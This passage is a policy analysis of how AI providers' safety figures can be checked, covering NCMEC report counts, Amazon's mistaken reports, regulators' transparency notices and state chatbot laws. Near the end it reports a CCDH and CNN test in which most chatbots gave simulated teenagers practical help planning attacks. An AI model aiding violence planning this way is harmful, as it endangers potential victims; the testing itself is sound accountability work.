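ADL, the American anti-hate organisation, objects in *Platform Transparency Reports* that nobody outside the companies can independently check the figures. Silverman suggests in *What is meaningful transparency?* that transparency probably isn't meaningful if a company alone decides which numbers to publish, how to calculate them and how often to release them. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report fails on all three counts, at least as OpenAI has described it so far.

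Facebook's reporting under NetzDG is the best counterexample to the critics' view. Its figure was so much lower than its competitors' that German journalists noticed at once, and they would have had no such figure to investigate if Facebook had published nothing. The regulator then used another of Facebook's reports as evidence against it. Facebook eventually put the form where users could find it, probably in part because of the fine.

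The same case also supports the critics, because journalists needed comparable figures from Twitter and YouTube, and the regulator needed the power to impose a fine. Heldt also found that the networks had expanded their review teams and answered most complaints within 24 hours, even though their reports were too flawed to be used to evaluate the law. The duty to act quickly seems to have changed their behaviour more than the duty to publish did. This fits Parsons's finding that voluntary reports by telecoms companies had only a limited effect.

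Another reply is to ask for a different kind of transparency. *Outside the Black Box* examines the DSA in terms of "observability", an idea from Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann. They want outsiders to be able to watch what a system does over time, instead of relying on the company's explanation of how it works. That works well for public posts, but with private chats outsiders would have to observe something else, such as how the system responds to invented users.

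Demanding ever more data also has drawbacks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Some Humility About Transparency* recommends standardising only the most essential figures, because even counts of removals and appeals are complicated. It also urges lawmakers to take their time over the rules and then be very reluctant to change them, since companies have to rebuild their software to collect new data. This is sensible advice for a company that handles millions of removals, but it is a weak excuse for leaving out police referrals. OpenAI made only about 200 in a quarter, few enough for one employee to track in a spreadsheet.

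## Checking a provider's counts against the recipients' counts

Outsiders can sometimes check a provider's figures without access to the company. If the provider publishes how many reports it sent and the recipient publishes how many it received, the two numbers should match. This check works best for child-safety reports, because US providers send them all to one recipient, NCMEC, which each year publishes how many it received from each company.

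### How well the counts match

Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, ran this check on seven companies for 2019 to 2023. For each company and year, Grimm subtracted the company's count from NCMEC's and divided the result by the average of the two, since either could be wrong. A positive difference means the company published a lower number than NCMEC.

| Company and year | Company's count | NCMEC's count | Difference |
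|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 1,472,221 | 1,470,958 | −0.1% |
| Reddit, 2022 | 52,592 | 52,592 | 0% |
| Amazon, 2022 | 67,073 | 70,157 | +4.5% |
| Pinterest, 2021 | 2,684 | 2,283 | −16.1% |
| Aylo (Pornhub), 2020 | 4,171 | 13,229 | +104.1% |

In 25 of the 27 pairs, the two numbers were within 5% of each other, and in six they were identical. Pornhub explained its large gap by saying that it had sent NCMEC the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution" and had left the duplicates out of its own figure.

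Where the counts differed, the company's was usually lower. Excluding outliers from Pinterest and Pornhub, the average shortfall was 1.2%, which is too small to mislead anyone. Grimm suspects that companies report lower counts because they want their platforms to look safe. Differences in scope could also explain a lower count. For example, Aylo's figures cover only Pornhub, while NCMEC's cover the whole company.

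The check works only if a company publishes the number of reports it sent, and many don't. Meta sent more than 84% of all CyberTipline reports in each of those years, but it publishes a rounded number of files removed instead. Discord published a chart titled "H2 2020 NCMEC Reports" that counted accounts rather than reports. Grimm noticed only because the figures were so far below NCMEC's. Over the years, Discord's account counts were between 34% and 83% of the number of reports NCMEC received from it.

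### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI publishes both the number of CyberTipline reports it sends and the number of pieces of content in them. The 2024 figures below come from the WIRED story *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the later figures come from OpenAI.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
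| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

In the first year, reports rose 79-fold but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, probably because OpenAI started sending a separate report for most files. If it had kept putting 3.4 pieces in each report, it would have sent about 21,700 reports in early 2025 instead of 75,027. The 23-fold rise in content is still much more than user growth can explain, since ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over a similar period. Better detection and new features for uploading images may account for much of the rest.

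According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC gave the New York Times figures for the first half of 2025, and the newspaper put OpenAI's reports at about 75,000. That matches OpenAI's own count of 75,027, but if the newspaper got its number from OpenAI rather than NCMEC, the match doesn't independently confirm the count.

The 126,597 reports for early 2026 will take longer to check. NCMEC's totals by company cover whole years, so readers will need its figures for 2026 and OpenAI's figures for both halves of that year.

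The totals may still differ a little. OpenAI's count includes supplemental reports, which add information about the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse of a child. If NCMEC treats a supplement as part of the original report, its total will be lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI may also report the same user or image several times. These repeats won't make the totals differ if both sides count every submission, but they mean that the 126,597 reports almost certainly concern fewer people than that. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing the number of supplements and of different users.

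Anthropic's figures for 2025 are much harder to check. It reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of the year, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 5,005 for the second half. The total is 5,618 pieces, but NCMEC's totals by company count reports, and a report can contain several pieces. NCMEC should have received about 5,600 reports if Anthropic put one piece in each, or about 1,900 if it put three in each, and either number would be consistent with what Anthropic published. Anthropic's figure of 15,079 for the first half of 2026 does count reports, so outsiders will be able to check it, but the change in units means they can't tell how much its reporting grew from 2025.

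### A million matching reports that were wrong

Matching counts do not show that the reports were correct. Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before training AI models on it, and reports what it finds through an account called Amazon AI Services. For 2024, Amazon reported 30,744 pieces of content and NCMEC counted 30,759 reports. For 2025, both counted about 1.1 million reports, nearly all of which were mistakes.

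The CyberTipline form has a box labelled "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked in its reports. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In January 2026 Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon said its software had matched files in training data to images of real victims.

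Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports, criticised both Amazon and NCMEC. Amazon had sent huge numbers of reports with almost no detail. But NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies ticked the box for things as different as an AI-made image, a user's request for one, and an old photograph found in training data.

In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about the reports, that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 of them. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, which Amazon retracted. Software of this kind can match files that are merely similar, so a company has to choose how close a match must be. Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything.

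The reports would have been of little use to police even if the matches had been right. NCMEC said the reports didn't contain the file or its hash. Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 to expect reports without enough information to act on, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The warning is a reasonable defence of the missing detail, since a company scanning the public web has no user account to report, but it doesn't excuse the false matches, which NCMEC learned about only in January 2026.

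The retractions have also made the counts harder to compare. Amazon now gives two totals for 2025: 1,120,171 reports filed and 26,500 reports of confirmed material. In May 2026, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* showed 1.5 million AI-related reports. By November, NCMEC had cut this to "more than 400,000", but its overall total for the year was still 21.3 million. If that total still includes the retracted reports, they make up about 5% of it. A reader who compared Amazon's 26,500 with an NCMEC count from before the retractions might conclude that Amazon had concealed a million reports.

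Comparing the two sides' counts can still reveal gaps in labelling as well as differences in totals. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labelled about 11,000 of their reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Someone relying on the companies' labels would have missed more than nine-tenths of these files.

### Reports that police can't use

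NCMEC also publishes how many reports give police enough to act on and how many are "informational", meaning they contain too little information or an image that many people have already reported. For 2025 it counted 18.8 million actionable reports and 4.5 million informational ones. These add up to 23.3 million, two million more than it received, and NCMEC doesn't explain why, so a recipient's numbers can be wrong or unclear too. About a fifth of the reports were informational, whichever total is right.

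That looks like an improvement, because Grimm wrote in 2024 that only about half of reports were actionable. Some of the improvement may come from a change in reporting. In 2024 NCMEC let companies "bundle" incidents linked to a single viral image or video into one report or a few, which removes many repeats that used to count as informational.

More than a tenth of companies' reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC names 12 companies where more than half of the reports had this problem. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI (an image-generation company), Character Technologies (which runs the chatbot service Character.AI) and X.AI (which makes the chatbot Grok). The list covers every company that sent at least 100 reports, and OpenAI isn't on it, so NCMEC must have been able to locate the offence in at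 least half of OpenAI's reports. This is a low standard, but it is one of the few facts about the quality of OpenAI's reports that doesn't come from OpenAI.

Police and NCMEC had complained about poor reports before the Amazon affair. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with company staff, police officers and NCMEC employees. Grimm cites its findings that the volume of reports had nearly overwhelmed NCMEC, and that people sharing abusive images as memes caused "considerable inefficiencies". Such memes can be illegal without giving police any information about a child in danger. In 2025 NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

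The study urged companies to put more engineers and staff into improving their reports. *The CyberTipline*, an article on what followed, listed this among the recommendations that nobody had yet taken up, although a Senate committee had backed an extra $4 million for NCMEC. In April 2026, Grassley wrote to several companies about reports that lacked the data police need, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in early 2026, but doesn't say the same of Character Technologies. NCMEC has also begun rebuilding its reporting system to collect clearer information, which it expects to take several years.

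OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) recommends that providers state who did what, where and when, and have a person review cases before reporting them. It also advises combining everything about one user or incident into a single report instead of filing one for each file. By its own figures, OpenAI's reports still averaged about one piece of content each in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may not have followed its advice yet, or reports without any files may lower the average enough to hide some large bundles.

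If OpenAI starts bundling, its count could fall sharply while its reports become more useful. The CyberTipline's total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025. NCMEC attributed part of the 2024 decline to bundling, and part to encryption and some companies reporting less. Someone who sees only the totals can't separate the good reason, bundling, from the bad ones. New laws can also raise the counts. Reports of adults enticing children online rose 158% in 2025, partly because the 2024 REPORT Act had made such reports mandatory.

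### The Justice Department's count of emergency disclosures

For threats of violence, the closest US equivalent to NCMEC's count is in a report that 18 U.S.C. § 2702(d) requires the Attorney General to send to the judiciary committees of both houses of Congress every year. The report must include the number of accounts about which the Justice Department received voluntary emergency disclosures. The FBI is part of the department, and OpenAI contacted the FBI in both of the referrals that the press described in detail. The count should therefore include both, if OpenAI relied on the emergency exception when it handed over the chats.

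The count can't be used to check OpenAI, because the law doesn't require a breakdown by company. The total includes a disclosure from OpenAI in the same way as a phone company's disclosure about a kidnapping. It also combines disclosures that a company volunteers with those it makes after an emergency request from the FBI. OpenAI leaves its referrals out of its emergency figures, so a reader would have to add its referrals to those figures before making any comparison.

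The total for all companies could still expose a large exaggeration. Suppose OpenAI said it had made 800 referrals to the FBI in a year, each about a different user, and the Justice Department reported receiving disclosures from all companies about only 300 accounts. (Both numbers are invented.) At least one figure would have to be wrong, or the two would have to use different definitions. If the department reported 5,000 accounts, OpenAI's figure would be possible but no better supported than before.

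The law also excludes disclosures made directly to most police, including sheriffs, city forces and police in other countries, even if those disclosures lead to an arrest. It requires a report to two committees but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The law requires the Attorney General to summarise the basis for disclosures of message contents in cases where the investigation closed without criminal charges. These summaries could help identify mistaken escalations, which a company's own figures can't easily do because police don't have to tell the company how a case ended. As in the Brazilian case, a lack of charges doesn't prove that the referral was a mistake. But if the summaries showed that many cases each rested on a single angry message, Congress would have good reason to ask whether companies' thresholds were too low.

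### Thousands of police forces and no common register

Police could supply better figures, but most forces have no reason to record them in a useful form. A local force that receives a warning from OpenAI will probably file it under the suspected offence, such as stalking or making threats, and may not record that it came from an AI company. To count such warnings later, an officer would have to search the notes.

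Surveying law enforcement agencies wouldn't help much either. The United States has about 18,000 of them. If OpenAI sent one referral directly to each of 200 agencies, a random sample of 500 agencies would include, on average, only five or six that had received one. An estimate based on so few cases would be far too uncertain to check OpenAI's total.

Adding up every agency's counts would create the opposite problem, because some warnings would be counted more than once. The warning about the Brazilian farmer passed from the FBI to two Brazilian authorities, and all three could truthfully report receiving a warning that originated with OpenAI. Their counts would add up to at least three, although OpenAI reported one man. Without a shared case number, nobody could remove the duplicates.

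Comparing counts should be easier in Canada. If OpenAI's promised contacts with Canadian police all run through one office, that office could publish how many referrals it receives. OpenAI would need to publish its own number for Canada. Germany's federal police could likewise publish how many urgent threats companies report through their portal.

A single receiving point would solve most of these problems. It could give each case a number, record which company sent it and when, and publish totals by company. It could also copy NCMEC's practice of naming companies whose reports police can't use. For reports of violence, it could publish how often each company sent only the user's side of the chat or gave no indication of where the user was. It would receive far fewer cases than NCMEC does, so it wouldn't need a system built for millions of reports.

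Two federal appeals courts have treated NCMEC as a government agent, according to Grimm, so if it opens a file without a warrant, that may count as an illegal search. Companies' own scans are legally safer only as long as they are voluntary, according to a passage from the Stanford study quoted by Techdirt. A law that made providers search every chat for threats could therefore put prosecutions at risk. The risk should be smaller for a body that receives only messages that a provider chose to look for and had its own reviewers read first.

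Sending every referral through one office could also cause delays. The Florida warning went through the FBI and reached local police weeks after the threatened deadline. For an immediate threat, a provider should be free to phone the local police first and register the case centrally afterwards, so that the referral is still counted but not delayed.

Even a perfect register couldn't reveal a case that a provider decided not to report. In June 2025, OpenAI would have recorded no referral for the Tumbler Ridge killer, and the Canadian police would have recorded none from OpenAI, so the two counts would have matched. To find that decision, someone would have had to review the cases that OpenAI's staff had considered and dismissed, and no recipient has access to those.

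## What regulators and legislatures can compel providers to disclose

A regulator with the power to demand answers can ask about cases that a company never reported to anyone. Australia has used this power on AI companion services, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. US states have mostly chosen instead to require annual counts of how often a chatbot directs a suicidal user to a helpline. Neither approach has yet produced a figure for police referrals.

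### Australia's questions to four companion services

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can send a company a notice with set questions about how it protects users. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the regulator can demand one report or a regular series, and that companies face civil penalties if they don't comply. In 2023 it fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material, and X lost its court challenge the following year.

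On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how they had dealt with child sexual exploitation, self-harm and pornography from July to September, how many staff worked on safety, how they tested their models and how often their detection tools made mistakes. The table draws on eSafety's March 2026 summary, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

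| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | – | 2 |
| Confirmed reports about child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Models with self-harm checks on users' messages | All | Some | None | Half |
| Directed users to help after detecting self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |

Sixteen of Character.AI's 37 safety staff were moderators. The company confirmed 5,333 reports in the three months, counting those about pornography, or about five per moderator per working day. The workload must have been heavier, because that figure leaves out reports the moderators rejected and anything flagged only by software. Even so, outsiders have a better basis for judging capacity at Character.AI than at OpenAI, whose review team they know mainly from a press description of it as tiny.

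Chub AI has no figure for self-harm because eSafety asked only for reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its terms of service, and those terms didn't specifically ban encouraging self-harm. A law that required providers to report "violations" involving violence would have the same flaw. Providers can't record breaches of rules they don't have, so the most permissive ones would look the safest.

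The answers also help readers interpret NCMEC's figures. If a company sends NCMEC no reports, the figures don't show whether it found nothing or didn't report what it found. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported child sexual exploitation to NCMEC or the police, yet both had confirmed user reports about it. Character.AI reported known abuse material that it detected in users' messages, but not new material.

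eSafety learned very little about error rates. Chub AI had none for its tools, and Nomi had stopped recording some of its rates. Chai described its rates as high, medium or low, depending on the tool. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, among other things, but eSafety's summary gives no numbers. A company can't disclose a figure it never recorded, even under an enforceable notice, so a legislature that wants error rates has to require companies to measure them first.

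eSafety didn't check the answers with technical tests, and one of them is hard to reconcile with its findings. It concluded that Chai didn't direct users to help when it detected self-harm. But Chai had told it that a special model took over in such cases and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai may have meant something weaker than a referral to a helpline, or it may have described a feature that didn't work.

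eSafety, the regulator, published a summary instead of the full answers and withheld some details, such as information that could affect public safety. It also converted the number of AI models each company used into percentages. Keeping some detection details secret is reasonable because users could exploit them, but readers have to trust eSafety's choice of what to publish.

eSafety's four notices didn't cover threats to other people, and none went to the provider of a large general-purpose assistant. In eSafety's survey of Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion, while 79% had used a companion or an assistant. A similar notice asking OpenAI how many Australians it had referred to police and how many cases its reviewers had dismissed would reveal much more about escalation.

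The companies also changed what they offered in Australia. Chub AI withdrew from the country after eSafety contacted it about the rules, Chai stopped offering free access there, and Character.AI ended chats for Australian users under 18. The notices probably contributed, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States, and stricter Australian rules on content for adults took effect in March 2026.

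### What California will count

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them by whether they can meet a user's social needs, regardless of how the company markets them. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the statute to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires them to give "the number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with the user.

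Under SB 243, the report can include "only" the listed items and "shall not include any identifiers or personal information about users". Readers don't need personal information to understand a total, but the limit to listed items excludes figures that would help them. An operator can't use the report to give its number of users, which would provide a denominator, or the number of different people who saw a notification. It could publish those figures elsewhere, but the law's reporting section doesn't require it to.

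Suppose two services each report 100,000 notifications. The first showed one notification to each of 100,000 people, and the second showed 20 to each of 5,000 people who kept returning to the subject. The second service has far fewer users in distress, but they may be in much greater danger. A third service could reach the same total by showing a helpline number to students who are only asking about the ending of *Romeo and Juliet*.

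The count also doesn't measure escalation, because a chatbot can show a helpline number without any person seeing the conversation. The count omits alerts to parents, messages to trusted contacts and police referrals.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the states with similar laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to detect suicidal expression and refer users to crisis resources, but their reporting duties differ. Washington's law requires operators to publish on their own websites the number of crisis notifications, which is much the same count that California requires. New York's law has no reporting requirement.

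Some of these laws require more than a helpline number. Several states' protocols must also cover violence to others, and Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for escalating cases in which a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Counting those cases would measure escalation more closely than counting all helpline messages.

State laws concentrate on children and self-harm partly for political reasons. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislative commission JCOTS, reports that several states focused on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The commission concluded that voluntary commitments had largely failed to prevent harm on social media, and recommended making transparency mandatory for chatbots.

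California has since added stronger rules to protect children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. They include a risk assessment before a new chatbot is released, a published child safety policy and independent audits. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state requires such audits of companion chatbots.

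Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Eichen and Leong, however, operators can respond to a credible and imminent threat by either alerting a linked parent or offering the child a direct link to a crisis line. Two companies with identical cases could therefore both comply with the law, even if one alerted thousands of parents and the other alerted none.

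SB 1119 doesn't amend the section that requires the annual count, judging by LegiScan's summary in *CA SB1119* (2026). An earlier version would have had the attorney general publish a yearly summary of each audit and let qualified researchers use anonymised audit data, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Outsiders would learn more from those two provisions than from the count, because auditors can examine individual decisions.

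### AB 1988 and a pause for human review

Another California bill, AB 1988, would count "credible crisis expressions", which are closer to escalation. These are statements that reasonably indicate, in context, that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or someone else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses the bill's 14 April version.

After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to warn the user and display the 988 crisis line. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would stop responding until a human moderator had read the statements in context, decided what to do under the company's published policy and recorded the reasons. The moderator could let the chat resume, close the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities". From 2028, operators would report each year on these pauses to the Office of Suicide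 Prevention, without identifying anyone.

Because each pause requires a human decision, the number of pauses would show roughly how many cases reached reviewers. The bill also covers threats to others, which SB 243's count leaves out. The documented reasons would be even more useful, because an auditor could use them to re-examine cases the moderator had dismissed. But the total number of pauses wouldn't show how many led to a call to the police, so the report would also need to break down the pauses by outcome.

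The review workload could be large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Assuming 2% of its 900 million weekly users are in California, that would be 27,000 people a week in the state. Assuming one in ten of them triggered a pause, moderators would have to review about 2,700 cases a week for California alone. Users would be cut off while they waited for review, and reviewers under that pressure might approve most cases after a glance.

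The Assembly passed the bill, which reached the Senate on 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's privacy committee and that the April text was still the latest version. A cable and broadband trade association opposed the bill because it considered the definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

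Canada had no equivalent of eSafety at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A bill to create an online safety regulator had lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. In February 2026 the government threatened to intervene because OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The promises OpenAI then made to Canada don't require it to publish any figures.

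Canadian privacy law probably wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from warning the police in 2025. PIPEDA, the main privacy statute for businesses, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. A separate exception lets a company report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative, without the same duty to notify. The exception a provider uses could determine whether the user learns of a referral, so its published policy should state which one it uses.

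In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom demand information from the services the Act covers and require transparency reports from certain large ones. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for social media and search. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, which leaves out some private chats. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties don't by themselves produce a count of reports to police, so Ofcom would learn about police referrals only if it asked.

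### A duty to have a policy or a duty to report

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a 2026 proposal by the New York University Center on Tech Policy for handling conversations that suggest someone is planning violence. Providers would have to maintain, disclose and follow a violence escalation policy. After human review, they would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities, and they would use their discretion when content was worrying but not clearly illegal. Some users in crisis could be directed to 988, the US crisis line, instead. Providers would have no general duty to monitor conversations, and accountability would depend on whether they had implemented the policy in good faith.

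Requiring providers to follow the policy is the most useful part. US consumer protection law already forbids companies to deceive customers about their practices, but a vague policy is hard to break. If the policy had to state who decides and what counts as "specific", an investigator could compare it with the records of individual cases. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that comparison might have settled whether OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team, as British Columbia alleges, and whether the company's rules allowed them to.

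But the proposal wouldn't necessarily have led to a referral. OpenAI said the account didn't meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk, and the proposed test is at least as strict. Without a duty to monitor, a provider could also comply while scanning very little, and make few referrals without breaking its policy. Providers should therefore at least have to disclose which kinds of danger they look for.

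A broader law could make providers report every credible threat they find. Supporters could point to therapists, who in many US states must act to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A reporting duty would also stop executives from suppressing a warning to avoid bad publicity. The EU's Article 18 already imposes part of this duty, at least on hosting services. Germany went further in 2022 by ordering large social networks to send certain illegal posts, including threats, to the federal police along with users' IP addresses. Google and Meta challenged the rule, and a court in Cologne found that it conflicted with EU law on which country may regulate an online company.

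The first civil-liberties objection to a broad duty is that it would discourage people from talking. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help controlling them may confide in a chatbot because it seems private. If every such confession could lead to a police visit, some of these people would tell no one, and their potential victims could be less safe as a result. Novelists and people venting after an argument would also have reason to censor themselves.

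The comparison with therapists is also weaker than it looks, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding whether to break confidentiality. A provider's reviewer usually has only text from a stranger and may not know whether the threatened person exists.

Penalties would probably make companies report too much, as BSA warned about Article 18. A provider that fails to report a killer faces fines, lawsuits and public anger, while an innocent user may never learn that they were reported. Amazon's million mistaken CyberTipline reports concerned files in training data, but a mistaken report about an identified person can lead to a search or an arrest. Requiring providers to search every chat could also endanger prosecutions, as compulsory scanning could in child-abuse cases.

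The NYU approach is therefore the better starting point, but only if providers must also disclose how many cases reach human review and how many of those go to the police. Otherwise the public would know each provider's rules but not how it applies them.

### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, requiring a company to publish figures may violate its constitutional right to free speech. In the leading case, X Corp. v. Bonta, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in September 2024 on AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year.

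Companies had to state whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to describe their policies on these categories and report how many items they had flagged and acted on in each. The court blocked these provisions because they probably compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects in terms chosen by the state. California argued that the law was a transparency measure, but the judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In February 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

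The blocked provisions included counts, so a legislature can't avoid the problem just by asking for numbers. A company has to decide what hate speech is before it can count how much it removed, but it can count the reports it sent to police without giving an opinion on which kinds of speech are harmful. That count shows what the company did with its customers' conversations.

A state could also argue that courts should apply an easier test to such a count. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Zauderer, states can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In 2022 another federal appeals court used this test to uphold a Texas law that made platforms publish counts of removals and other actions. That ruling offers only limited support because the Supreme Court threw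 out the judgment in 2024, finding that the lower courts hadn't properly analysed the full scope of the Texas law and a similar one in Florida.

Providers could reply that referring users to police is controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to a compelled notice about state-funded services, including abortion, partly because abortion was so controversial. But that law made clinics advertise services some of them opposed, whereas a provider reporting its own referrals doesn't have to promote anyone else's message.

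By this reasoning, SB 243's count of helpline notifications looks fairly safe. Adam's Law may be more vulnerable because it requires operators to assess how their products could harm children. In August 2024, the same western appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Adam's Law is narrower, covering harms such as physical injury and privacy intrusions, but a company could still object that the law forces it to write the state's warnings.

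Breakdowns by type of harm would be the hardest figures to defend in court. "Threat to kill a named person" is much closer to a factual description than "extremism", and true threats have little constitutional protection. A state could also let each provider use its own categories, as long as the provider published its definitions. That would make the law easier to defend but make it harder for readers to compare providers.

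## Measuring missed and mistaken escalations through tests and audits

Even a law that survived every court challenge could only make a provider publish what its records contain, and those records don't identify dangers that nobody noticed. Measuring errors requires looking for them. Outsiders can do this to a limited extent by posing as users. Auditors with access to a provider's files could do much more, but dangerous conversations are so rare that auditors would have to choose carefully which conversations to read.

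### How ten chatbots answered would-be attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested how ten chatbots respond to teenagers who seem to be planning violence. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios involving school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that they included hints of the user's motives, such as racist cues and "incel" slang. The chats moved step by step from grievance and distress to practical planning, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026).

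The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of their responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude refused in 68% of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, while the other eight helped more often than not. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot counts equally in the 12% average, the other nine did so in about 5%.

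Gizmodo found the results surprising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed just over 700 responses, or about 70 for each chatbot. With so few responses, My AI's 54% refusal rate has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points, so the true rate may be below half. The results are also out of date for some products, since Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models after the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

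This test measured the chatbots' replies, which reveal very little about escalation. A company whose chatbot refuses every request could still be the worst at warning the police. At OpenAI, separate software scans conversations, and reviewers see what it flags. When ChatGPT gave a campus map to a user posing as a school shooter, OpenAI's software may have flagged the account a minute later. When Claude refused to say where to buy a gun and suggested a crisis line, Anthropic may have done nothing further. The researchers would have noticed if a company had banned one of their accounts, but they couldn't have seen a flag that a reviewer dismissed.

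Testing the later stages would require a threat convincing enough for a reviewer to call the police. It would probably need a plausible target, a weapon and a date, and the more convincing these were, the more dangerous the test would be. It could send armed officers to someone's door, and it would delay reviewers from reaching real threats. The tester could also face prosecution. Warning the local police wouldn't remove the danger, because the tester can't know which force the provider will contact.

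Outsiders can test some other safeguards, such as bans, more safely. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer, she opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT before the attack, according to Security Management. Testers could get an account banned for something like spam and see how easily they can return. The test would be imperfect, since a provider may watch more closely for people it banned over violence.

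### Tests of parental alerts and user reports

Parental alerts are the easiest kind of escalation to test because the tester can play both the teenager and the parent. The failed alerts that Chakarian reported came from such a test, which the Youth AI Safety Institute published as *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

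The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

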